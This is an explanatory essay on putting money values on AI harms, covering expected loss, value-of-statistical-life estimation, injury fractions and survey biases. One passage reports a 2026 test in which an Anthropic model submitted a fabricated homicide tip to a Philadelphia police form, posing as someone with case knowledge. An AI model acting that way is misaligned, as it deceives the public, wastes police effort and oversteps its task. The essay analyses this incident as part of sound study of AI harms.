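# Putting prices on AI harms: methods, evidence and limits

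## What a price on harm is and what it is for

Pricing the harms of artificial intelligence means expressing in money the damage that AI systems do or might do, such as stolen funds, wrong diagnoses, lost privacy and deaths. The practice is much older than AI. Courts award damages for broken limbs, insurers charge premiums to cover fires that may never happen, and governments weigh the cost of a road barrier against the deaths it would prevent. Money gives people a common unit for comparing different harms and adding them up. Without a common unit, a regulator has no agreed way to rank complaints about a voice-cloning service that swindlers use against complaints about a medical chatbot that gives bad advice. Pricing both harms could help it decide which deserves attention first.

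People disagree about how far AI harms can be priced. Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as dignity and money, are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures both. But much of the disagreement arises because people who ask for "the cost" of an AI harm often want different things from the answer.

### Harm, risk and expected loss

Harm means being worse off than in some other situation, so its size depends on which situation is used for comparison. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a person's actual level of well-being with a default level and with the level a different action would have produced. The harm is the lower of those two levels minus the actual level, or zero if the result is negative or the action did not cause the outcome. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly freezes an account and the customer loses $500 in missed payments.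 If the default is no loss, and the customer would have lost nothing had the system left the account alone, the harm is $500. If the customer would have lost $200 to a fee anyway, the harm is $300.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a working definition in which an AI harm occurs when someone or something experiences harm, or the potential for it, with a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. CSET separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify (an injury, a financial loss), from intangible harm, which has no material effect or which nobody can observe directly. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Risk belongs with harm that may occur, since it consists of possible bad outcomes, each with a probability and a size.

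Expected loss summarizes a risk as a single number, found by multiplying the probability of each harmful outcome by its size and adding the results. For example, a retailer that lets an AI agent handle refunds might face a 10% chance each year of an error that costs $2 million and a 1% chance of a data breach that costs $100 million. The error contributes $0.2 million to the expected loss and the breach contributes $1 million, for a total of $1.2 million a year, although in most years the retailer loses nothing. The breach accounts for five sixths of the total, and its probability is also the harder one to know. If the true chance of a breach is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss rises to $2.2 million.

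The number also leaves out information that people care about. Beckers and colleagues discuss two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The expected loss of life is the same, at 20 patients in 100, yet doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier compared each treatment with no treatment and concluded that Treatment 1 harms nobody while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues, who also compare the treatments with each other, put the share harmed at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. The two groups agree on how many patients die but disagree about which deaths to count as harm done by the treatment.

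Another difficulty is that summing over people treats one person's unit of harm as equal to anyone else's. Beckers and colleagues compare two hypothetical policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first harms people at random, and the second harms only members of a single poor minority. The totals are the same, but most people would object far more to the second. The paper takes up a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to adjust each person's probability of harm before adding. A policy certain to hurt one known individual then no longer scores the same as one that spreads the same expected harm thinly over everyone.

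Calculating an expected loss also requires a value for each outcome. When an outcome has no market price, economists usually start from what people would trade for it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to avoid a harm or a risk. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as payment for bearing it. The two can differ because a person's means limit what they can pay but not what they can refuse. Someone with $1,000 in the bank can offer at most about that much to keep their medical records private, but can turn down $50,000 to have them published. Choosing between the measures therefore involves a judgement about rights, since willingness to pay suits cases where people must buy their own safety, and willingness to accept suits cases where others must buy permission to endanger them.

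The standard figure for the risk of death is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If a million people would each pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million. Economists estimate it largely from people's wages and purchases.

### Three jobs for a price

People use a price on harm to choose between policies, to compensate victims, and to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. The right price can differ widely between these uses, as one hypothetical case shows.

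A million people a year use an AI symptom checker. A flaw in it gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so on average one user a year dies because of it. The developer could remove the flaw for $6 million a year.

A regulator has to decide whether to require the repair. Nobody knows yet who will die, so the regulator needs the value that a million users place on removing a very small risk. At a VSL of $10 million, the repair is worth more than it costs, and the regulator should require it.

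Now suppose the regulator did nothing and an 80-year-old user died. A court must decide what the developer owes the family. Compensatory damages, the money a court awards to make up for a victim's loss, might cover the medical bills, the funeral and the support the family has lost. Suppose these come to $1 million. The court has made no mistake in awarding a tenth of the VSL, because the user can no longer be compensated and the award covers only what money can repair for the survivors.

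Making the developer bear the cost of the risk requires a third figure. Deaths from bad medical advice are hard to trace, and perhaps families can link only one in four to the tool. A developer that pays $1 million for each death traced to it can expect to pay $250,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the flaw alone. For its expected bill to equal the $10 million of harm, it has to pay $40 million for each traced death. If a court gave one family the full $40 million, that family would also receive the money for three other deaths. The court could award the amount above compensation as punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, or a legislature could collect it as a fine.

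So the same death has a price of $10 million, $1 million or $40 million, and each is correct for its purpose. Using a figure for a different purpose can lead to bad decisions. For example, a developer that used the court's $1 million in its safety planning would conclude that a $6 million repair was a waste.

### Who wants the figures

Regulators mostly have the first job in mind. The European Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act, which Beckers and colleagues quote, would class a system as high-risk after weighing "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". Expected loss combines the same two quantities, but calculating it requires a unit for severity, which the proposal lacks. The passage covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Without a price for each, officials sort systems into classes by judgement. With prices, they could multiply each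 harm's price by its probability, add the results, and compare the total with what a rule would cost companies to follow.

Courts have less freedom to leave a harm unpriced. Once a judge or jury finds an AI company liable for damages, the court must set a sum, however unusual the injury. Insurers need a figure before any loss occurs, because they must quote a premium. Their figure covers only the claims they would have to pay, so it leaves out harm to people who cannot sue anyone.

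AI developers face a version of the regulator's choice. When a company sets a risk threshold, the level of danger above which it will add safeguards or hold a model back, it is deciding how much harm is too much. With a price on harm, it could judge whether a six-week delay would reduce expected loss enough to be worthwhile, and whether its next safeguard should address cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a developer also has a motive to set the price too low, because it keeps the revenue from a release while people outside the company bear much of the harm.

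Little groundwork exists for pricing AI harms. CSET built its framework to help analysts identify and sort AI harms consistently, and left the severity and spread of harm to future versions.

### Two events of 2026

Putting a price on an actual AI harm requires measuring it, attributing it and valuing it. Measuring means establishing what happened, to whom and how much, in whatever units suit. Attributing means working out how much of the harm would not have happened without AI. Valuing means converting that share into money. Two events of 2026 are hard to price in nearly opposite ways.

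On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own account of the attack. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance caught the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they lured a second engineer with a fake job interview and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying wallets.

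The Binance theft was a loss of money, but its size depends on when it is measured and whose loss is counted. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, reported that other companies had frozen about $2.5 billion of the stolen funds, leaving a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion. By 3 November, according to Constantin, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, and the net loss had fallen to about $3.5 billion. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. The company has also promised to cover every customer's loss, so a customer may have lost little beyond some days without access to withdrawals, while Binance has lost billions. For society as a whole, theft moves wealth from one holder to another, so the harm depends on what the thieves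 do with the money. The FBI blames a North Korean group, though North Korea denies it, and Roberts expects the money to be spent on weapons, a harm that would not appear in any exchange's accounts.

The main dispute is over how much of the theft to attribute to AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only novelty was the victim's own AI tool. He said the poisoned software, the fake recruiter and the reused credentials were classic methods, and "none of it required a model". Roberts found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack directly, but took its speed as a sign that the thieves had used AI to sharpen their methods. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on the technology, saying in an interview that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7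 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). There is also a weaker link to AI, since the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*). Under CSET's definition, the internal tool in October probably should count, but the June step should not, because no AI system did anything at that step.

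How much of the loss to attribute to AI depends on whether the attackers would have succeeded without it. They already controlled one engineer's computer when they turned to the AI tool, and they might have reached the other two some other way. If they would certainly have failed without the tool, AI accounts for the whole $6.3 billion. If they had a 70% chance of succeeding anyway, AI added 30% of the loss in expectation, or about $1.9 billion. If they would have succeeded regardless, it added nothing. The price can therefore differ by billions of dollars depending on a guess about what would have happened without the tool.

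The second event involved no money. In a test on 18 July, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was never passed on to the police. Anthropic discovered the episode only on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About* (2026), and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026).

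Anthropic has confirmed that its model wrote the tip, so attribution is simple, but the company and the police measure the harm differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases of this kind that the company had found as having "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said these "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system passing off an invention as a person's knowledge of a homicide. They called the two-month delay unacceptable and spoke of real victims and grieving families. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic was counting consequences, while the police were also objecting to the act itself and to what the next such tip might do.

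The false tip damaged something like the public's ability to trust that a murder tip comes from a person, and nothing similar is sold on a market. Compensation would be close to zero, since no detective followed the lead and there is no sign that a family heard of it before news outlets did. A regulator would reach a higher figure, because a rule also has to cover the tips that get through. Suppose one fabricated tip in fifty gets past the spam filter and wastes $20,000 of detectives' time. The expected loss is then $400 per fabricated tip, including those the filter catches. That figure excludes the harm of giving a family false hope or casting suspicion on an innocent person.

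## What pay and purchases say about the value of avoiding death

Economists estimate the VSL mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job earn an extra $10 million a year in total, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. The VSL is therefore $10 million, which is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assumes that payment rises in proportion to risk when risks are small, so someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $2,000 to avoid a risk twice as large. This assumption fails once the payment takes a substantial part of a person's income, so the method does not suit large risks.

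When US officials first weighed safety measures against their cost, in the 1960s and 1970s, they valued a life at the victim's expected earnings. This method gave a retired person's life almost no value. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling shifted attention to what people would pay to reduce a risk. He predicted that a great many strangers would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He expected few people to donate if Massachusetts hospitals declined for lack of tax money and slightly more patients died. Most safety rules concern anonymous deaths like those in the hospitals, and the VSL is a price for deaths of this kind.

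### Evidence from wages

Real jobs differ in much more than danger. Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, used regression to separate the effect of risk on pay from everything else. They matched a 1967 survey of US households with insurance records of death rates, which gave them 907 men in 37 hazardous occupations. Their equation had this form:

weekly wage = a + b × risk + c × (other characteristics) + random error

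The other characteristics included region, age, education, race, family size, hours worked, union membership, industry and broad type of occupation. The coefficient b estimates how much more a man earns for one more unit of risk when all of these are the same. With risk measured in extra deaths per 100,000 men a year, b was $0.0352 a week. Men facing an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, close to the sample average, therefore earned $3.52 more a week, or $176 over a working year of 50 weeks. A thousand men would together give up $176,000 to prevent the one death expected among them.

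The estimate was imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval from slightly below zero to about $380,000. Replacing the occupation variables with an index of social status raised the estimate to $260,000. Without any controls, men in riskier jobs earned less, presumably because men who can earn more tend to choose safer work. The risk data were also odd, with an extra death rate for waiters three times that for firefighters. Some of that difference probably came from the health and habits of the people who took each job, though Thaler and Rosen attributed the rates to the hazards of the jobs themselves.

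Later researchers had better data. The US government now counts every fatal workplace injury and classifies it by industry and occupation, and some economists follow the same workers from job to job so that fixed differences between people cannot distort the results. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation found 15 studies that used the official count and relied on nine of them. Their estimates of the value of preventing a death ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars and averaged $9.1 million. The department rejected two other estimates, of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, because it judged them implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average by more than a third, to $12.7 million.

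Some critics reject the whole approach. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, defends the economist Peter Dorman's view that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. Workers can demand higher pay for danger only if they know about it and can afford to turn the job down. Thaler and Rosen thought that people who face a risk every day have good reason to learn about it. But their own data give the critics some support. When they let the premium vary between groups, it was about $8 a week larger for union members at a risk of 1 in 1,000. The premium seems to depend on bargaining power as well as taste for safety, in which case the pay of workers with little power understates what they would want for the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and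 Safety Risks*, nonetheless call the wage premium the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. The premium appears across many data sets, but it is less clear that it measures what workers would freely accept.

### Evidence from purchases

Consumers also trade money for safety. Suppose a carmaker offers a $300 feature that reduces the owner's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000 over the life of the car. An informed buyer who buys it for safety alone has a VSL of at least $6 million, and one who declines has a VSL below that. Each decision gives only an upper or lower limit, so researchers need many products at different prices to narrow the range.

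According to the US Department of Transportation, this method works best for cars, because the price of a safety feature is visible and buyers can choose among several. Bicycle helmets are harder to use, since they also differ in style and comfort. Fastening a seat belt takes only time and some inconvenience, and the researcher has to guess what those are worth. Thaler and Rosen had considered using such everyday choices, and noted that many drivers left their belts unfastened even after the law required carmakers to install them. But they doubted that these choices could yield convincing estimates.

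### Combining the studies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has published a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. It covers 277 studies and more than 4,000 estimates, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives averages of $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union, $7.1 million for OECD members and $2.7 million for the world, all in 2022 dollars. These averages draw on wage and purchase studies and on surveys that ask people about hypothetical risks. The OECD's previous recommendation for its members, made in 2012, would be $4.6 million after updating for inflation and income. The increase of more than half reflects newer studies and different statistics, not a sudden change in how much people value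 safety.

Publication bias can distort any such average. A researcher whose regression gives a negative VSL, which would mean that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs, will suspect a mistake and may never publish it. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible. Suppose five equally careful studies find −$2 million, $2 million, $6 million, $10 million and $14 million. The average is $6 million, but if the two lowest results are not published, the published average is $10 million. For its *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, the OECD registered its search procedure in advance, removed extreme outliers and gave more weight to precise estimates, which are less likely to be far from the truth by chance. These steps limit the influence of erratic results, but they cannot recover unpublished ones.

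### The official figures

US agencies use higher values than the OECD recommends. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. For 2022, the year of the OECD's prices, the department's figure was $12.5 million, while the OECD's figure for the US was $8.5 million. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been using roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

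Much of the VSL's rise over time comes from a formula. The US Department of Transportation multiplies the old value by the growth in prices and by the growth in real income, with the income term raised to a power called the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. From 2012 to 2015 prices grew by 3.23% and real incomes by 1.79%, so with an elasticity of 1 the unrounded $9.14 million became $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million. The department reviewed overall estimates of the elasticity from about 0.5 to 1.6, and one of the studies found 2.24 among people on low incomes. The department chose 1 as a moderate figure while the research remained unsettled. The choice makes little difference over three years but a large one when analysts adapt a value from a rich country for use in a poor one.

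Agencies mostly don't adjust for age. The US Department of Transportation applies one value to everybody, whatever their age or income. HHS also publishes a value per year of life for measures that change life expectancy, which Kearsley puts at $611,000 when future years are discounted at 3% a year. The two methods can give very different values. If the 80-year-old killed by the symptom checker in the earlier example had the equivalent of seven discounted years left, the per-year method would value the loss at $4.3 million instead of $14.1 million.

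Adjusting the value of a life for age is politically difficult, whether the adjustment lowers the value for older people or raises it for children. The EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and the outcry discouraged other agencies from doing the same. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the policy in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission pointed out that the evidence came from four surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the policy would have halved the value of a person's safety on their 18th birthday. It also worried about appearing to inflate the benefits of its rules. These concerns are also relevant to AI products for children, such as chatbots in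 toys, for which a regulator might want to use a higher figure.

The EPA made a more drastic change in January 2026, when it stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by cutting fine-particle and ozone pollution (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency considered its past valuations too uncertain. In a passage quoted by Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*, it promised to keep quantifying emissions until it is "confident enough in the modeling" to price their effects. The rule in question costs industry about $22.6 million a year. At the EPA's old VSL, preventing two deaths a year would have justified that cost. With no value on deaths, only the cost appears in dollars. Newsday reported that W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped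 develop the government's methods, called the use of a zero value "unprecedented".

Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving the figure out. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, observes that regulators have always had to work with uncertain estimates. The usual remedy is to repeat the calculation with a high and a low value and see whether the decision changes. The Department of Transportation and HHS both updated their values in March 2026, so the EPA's decision is not a general retreat from the VSL. It could still become a precedent for AI rules, whose effects on health are even harder to model than those of soot.

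### Injuries, and a fleet of self-driving cars

Most accidents injure people without killing them. Studies of what people would pay to avoid injury mostly cover an average workplace injury, so they don't provide separate values for a sprain and a broken spine. The US Department of Transportation instead starts from health research on how much each injury reduces the victim's quality of life over their remaining years. It groups injuries by severity and values each group at a fraction of the VSL.

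Suppose a company's self-driving cars cover a billion miles in a year, and their crashes cause four deaths and 587 injuries. The table prices these deaths and injuries using the department's fractions and its current VSL of $14.2 million. The injury examples come from *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Severity | Examples | Fraction of VSL | Value per case | Cases | Total |
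|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Sprained finger, first-degree burn | 0.003 | $42,600 | 500 | $21.3 million |
| Moderate | Brief concussion, crushed toe | 0.047 | $667,400 | 60 | $40.0 million |
| Serious | Several broken ribs, crushed hand | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 20 | $29.8 million |
| Severe | Ruptured spleen, crushed leg | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 5 | $18.9 million |
| Critical | Severed spinal cord, extensive burns | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 2 | $16.8 million |
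| Death | | 1 | $14,200,000 | 4 | $56.8 million |

The harm comes to about $184 million, or 18 cents a mile. Injuries account for more than two thirds of it. The figure leaves out damaged vehicles and blocked roads. It also leaves out hospital bills, which the OECD advises analysts to add separately.

Whether the fleet is dangerous depends on the alternative. Suppose human drivers covering the same miles would have caused six deaths, 20 moderate injuries and 300 minor ones, with the other rows unchanged. The harm they caused would total $177 million. The fleet kills two fewer people, which is worth $28.4 million, but its additional moderate and minor injuries cost $35.2 million. A regulator who used the full table would therefore narrowly prefer the human drivers, even though one who counted only deaths would prefer the fleet.

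A different VSL would not reverse that ranking, because each injury is valued as a fixed fraction of the VSL. The fleet causes harm equal to 12.9 deaths, and the human drivers cause harm equal to 12.5. But if a moderate injury counted as 0.03 of a death instead of 0.047, the fleet would cause less harm than the human drivers. Whether self-driving cars are judged safer than people can therefore depend on how bad a moderate injury, such as a brief concussion, is considered to be, and the official fraction for moderate injuries is an average over many different ones.

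The choice of VSL can determine the decision when harm is compared with money. Suppose better sensors would prevent half of the fleet's harm in every row for $70 million a year. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit is $92 million, so the sensors are worth buying. Dividing the cost by the 6.5 deaths' worth of harm prevented gives a break-even VSL of $10.8 million. This is well inside the HHS range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, so a company that declined to buy the sensors could cite the low end of that range in its defence.

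Agencies also disagree about how to value several injuries to one person. The US Department of Transportation counts only the worst injury, while the FAA, which is part of that department, tells analysts to add up the values of all the injuries. Under the FAA's method, two critical injuries to one passenger are valued more highly than a death.

Crash injuries are a poor guide to slower harms, such as an illness an AI system fails to detect. For illness, HHS prices quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of perfect health as 1 and a year of poor health as less. Kearsley gives a value of $726,000 for each, at a 3% discount rate. If a missed diagnosis reduces a patient's quality of life by a fifth for five years, the loss is about one quality-adjusted life year, or roughly $726,000.

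### From dangerous jobs to AI

A death in a self-driving taxi resembles a death in any other car, and the US Department of Transportation already uses one value for preventing a death, whatever the nature of the risk. But its reasons are partly practical, and the underlying evidence comes from workers who were paid to take small, fairly familiar risks. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving taxi has not agreed to the risk and is not paid for it.

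The difference probably makes the standard VSL too low for imposed risks. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their employers can pay them less than a random member of the public would demand. An AI system that endangers everybody also endangers cautious people. Thaler and Rosen also left out what family and friends would pay for a person's safety, and described their estimates as conservative. Nobody has measured how large the correction should be for AI.

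Prices also reveal little about people's values when people don't know the risks. Suppose workers accept an extra $500 a year for a risk of death that they believe is 1 in 20,000 but is really 1 in 10,000. Their VSL is $10 million by their own beliefs, but a researcher who uses the true risk will calculate $5 million. Lumberjacks can at least see colleagues get hurt, whereas users of a medical chatbot have no comparable way to learn how often it gives fatal advice. The prices they pay for AI products therefore contain almost no information about the value of safety.

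There is only thin evidence that dread raises the value of a statistical life (VSL) further, though many people assume that dread or lack of control does so. In its meta-analysis, the OECD found that cancer had a significant effect on the VSL, but it recommends no adjustment for the type of risk, partly because cancers vary too much for a single premium. The OECD also describes work by Alberini and Ščasný, who used a pair of identical surveys and found that the VSL for cancer risk rose by 41% between 2014 and 2019. They attributed the rise to higher incomes and lower dread, but if dread made people pay more, lower dread should have reduced the VSL.

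There is even less evidence on how people's control over a risk affects the value of avoiding death. The OECD coded each estimate by type of risk, including crime, disasters, viruses and work, and by whether death would come soon or late. It did not code whether people had chosen the risk or could control it, so we cannot tell from its advice against adjustments whether imposed AI risks should be given a higher value. For now, a regulator could reasonably use the standard VSL for ordinary accidents involving AI and treat it as a lower bound where the victims had no choice.

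The method is also less suited to shared risks. The VSL assigns the same total value to a thousand separate deaths as to a thousand deaths in one town on one day. The regression cannot measure any extra loss when the deaths occur together, such as the collapse of the town itself, because the workers in its data mostly face their risks separately.

### Richer and poorer victims

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so values drawn from behaviour are lower for preventing the deaths of poor people. The OECD recommends scaling the VSL by national income per head, with a default elasticity of 1. If the US figure is $8.5 million, the VSL for a country with a tenth of US income per head would be $850,000. It would be $2.7 million with an elasticity of 0.5 and $270,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. A developer that used these figures to plan its safety work would put far more effort into preventing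 errors that kill Americans than into preventing the same errors in a poorer market.

Defenders of scaling reply that it respects what people want to do with their own money. A government that required its citizens to buy safety at US prices would leave them less for food and schools, which they may need more. Scaling is also practical because most countries lack reliable estimates of their own. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, propose starting from US wage studies and adjusting for income. But the adjustment is cruder than the arithmetic suggests, since the OECD's averages for the United States and the European Union are almost equal even though US income per head is much higher.

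Another reply is to use one value for everyone, as US agencies do within their own country. Farrow (2021), in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, shows that a uniform value already gives extra weight to the poor. If the elasticity is 1, a person with half the average income would pay half the average amount for the same reduction in risk. Valuing that person's benefit at the full average therefore doubles the weight of their dollars. Farrow uses the implied weights to analyse how policies affect rich and poor. An agency that applied the weights to deaths but ignored them when a rule raised the price of electricity would treat the same people inconsistently.

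The OECD allows a single value for avoiding a death to be used across borders in some cases, such as shared EU policies or measures against climate change, although most studies still adjust it by country. There is a good case for also using a single value for AI systems that one company sells worldwide. The argument for adjusting by country is strongest when the people at risk pay for their own protection, because it keeps them from buying more safety than they want. When a developer in a rich country creates the risk and would pay to fix it, a lower value for deaths abroad saves money only for the developer.

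## Surveys and experiments that ask people to price harm

Economists can use wages and purchases to price only what people already buy and sell. People can't buy protection against having their face put into a fake pornographic video, and they aren't paid extra to let a biased algorithm screen their loan application. For harms like these, economists rely on stated preferences, meaning what people say they would pay or choose.

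In contingent valuation, researchers describe a harm and a way to prevent it, then ask people the most they would pay for the prevention. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes the method as a way to value public goods that people care about simply because they exist, such as a species they will never see. In an open-ended version, respondents name their own sum. In a yes-or-no version, researchers quote different prices to different groups and record how many people accept each one. If 60% accept $10 and 35% accept $50, the maximum for about a quarter of people lies between those two prices. The average depends heavily on people who accept very high prices. If a fifth of respondents accept $1,000, the highest price offered, they add at least $200 to the average, and researchers cannot tell from the data how much more.

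In a choice experiment, researchers infer the price. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, one of which is cost. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which uses the method to compare ethical principles for AI systems, sets out the underlying assumption: people pick whichever option gives them the most utility, so their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Suppose a survey describes medical chatbots that differ in monthly price and in serious errors per 10,000 consultations, and the choices best fit this equation:

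utility = −0.3 × errors − 0.1 × price + random error

One fewer error raises utility by 0.3, as much as a $3 price cut, so people are willing to pay $3 a month for each error avoided. In the most common version of the model, the probability that someone picks chatbot A over chatbot B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's advantage in utility before the random term is added. If A makes three fewer errors and costs $6 more, d is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and about 57% of people choose A.

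### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) tested whether people who agree about how badly a company behaved also agree about what it should pay. The 899 participants were eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short accounts of a customer suing a company over an injury, and assumed that the court had already awarded $200,000 in compensatory damages. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second used the same scale to rate how severely the company should be punished, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. Each account had one version with a medium-sized company and one with a large company, and four accounts also varied whether the injury was milder or more serious, making 28 versions in all.

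Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked the cases almost identically by deserved punishment. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a nontechnical account of the same study, reports a median correlation between groups of 0.99. The researchers simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median as the verdict. When two independent sets of these juries judged the same 28 cases, their verdicts correlated at 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only at 0.42 for dollars. In the case people wanted to punish most, the 95% range for the award ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

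The likely reason is that the rating scale has a maximum and dollar awards do not, so jurors have to decide for themselves what sum counts as severe. Suppose one juror awards $200,000 in a mild case and $500,000 in a worse one, while another awards $10,000 and $25,000. They agree that the worse case deserves two and a half times as much, but the first juror's awards are 20 times as large as the second's. The awards also varied with the size of the company, which had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings. The average award was about $1.01 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones.

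The study has limits as a guide to AI harms. It covered only injuries from products, and Sunstein and colleagues warned that people might agree less about discrimination or sexual harassment. Exxon, which had an interest in casting doubt on jury awards, paid for the research. The simulated jurors never talked to each other. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman later studied more than 500 mock juries that did deliberate, and found that a jury's award was systematically higher than the figure its median member had favoured beforehand.

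A large survey can average away much of the disagreement between individuals. The correlation between the dollar awards of simulated juries rose to 0.80 when each jury had 30 members. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports that, with the whole sample, median awards ranked the 28 cases much as the punishment ratings did, with a correlation of 0.92. But a larger sample does not help when the question biases everyone's answers in the same direction.

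### When the number of victims hardly matters

In the best-known example, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third, so the price per bird varied about ninetyfold depending on the version of the question. Exxon commissioned this research too, because it expected a survey to feature in claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in a later foreword that the company had not influenced the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

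Kahneman and colleagues think that respondents picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and put a price on how that image makes them feel. The number of birds barely affects the price. The same thing happens when the victims are people. British respondents would pay only 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries, and in a laboratory study a tenfold increase in the number of lives saved had no effect on the price. A survey about deepfakes would probably have the same problem. Respondents could base their answers on the thought of one humiliated victim, whether the tool had harmed a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

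Some surveys find that willingness to pay rises with the size of the harm, but only weakly. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, which Kahneman and colleagues also describe, the risk of death rose by a factor of about 600 between versions of the question, while willingness to pay rose by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. The implied value of preventing one death therefore fell by a factor of about 150. This is a serious problem for survey-based VSL estimates, which rely on payment rising in proportion to risk.

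Answers also depend on what else respondents are considering. In one study, people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first set an overall budget for environmental protection and then divided it, they gave the coast 29 cents.

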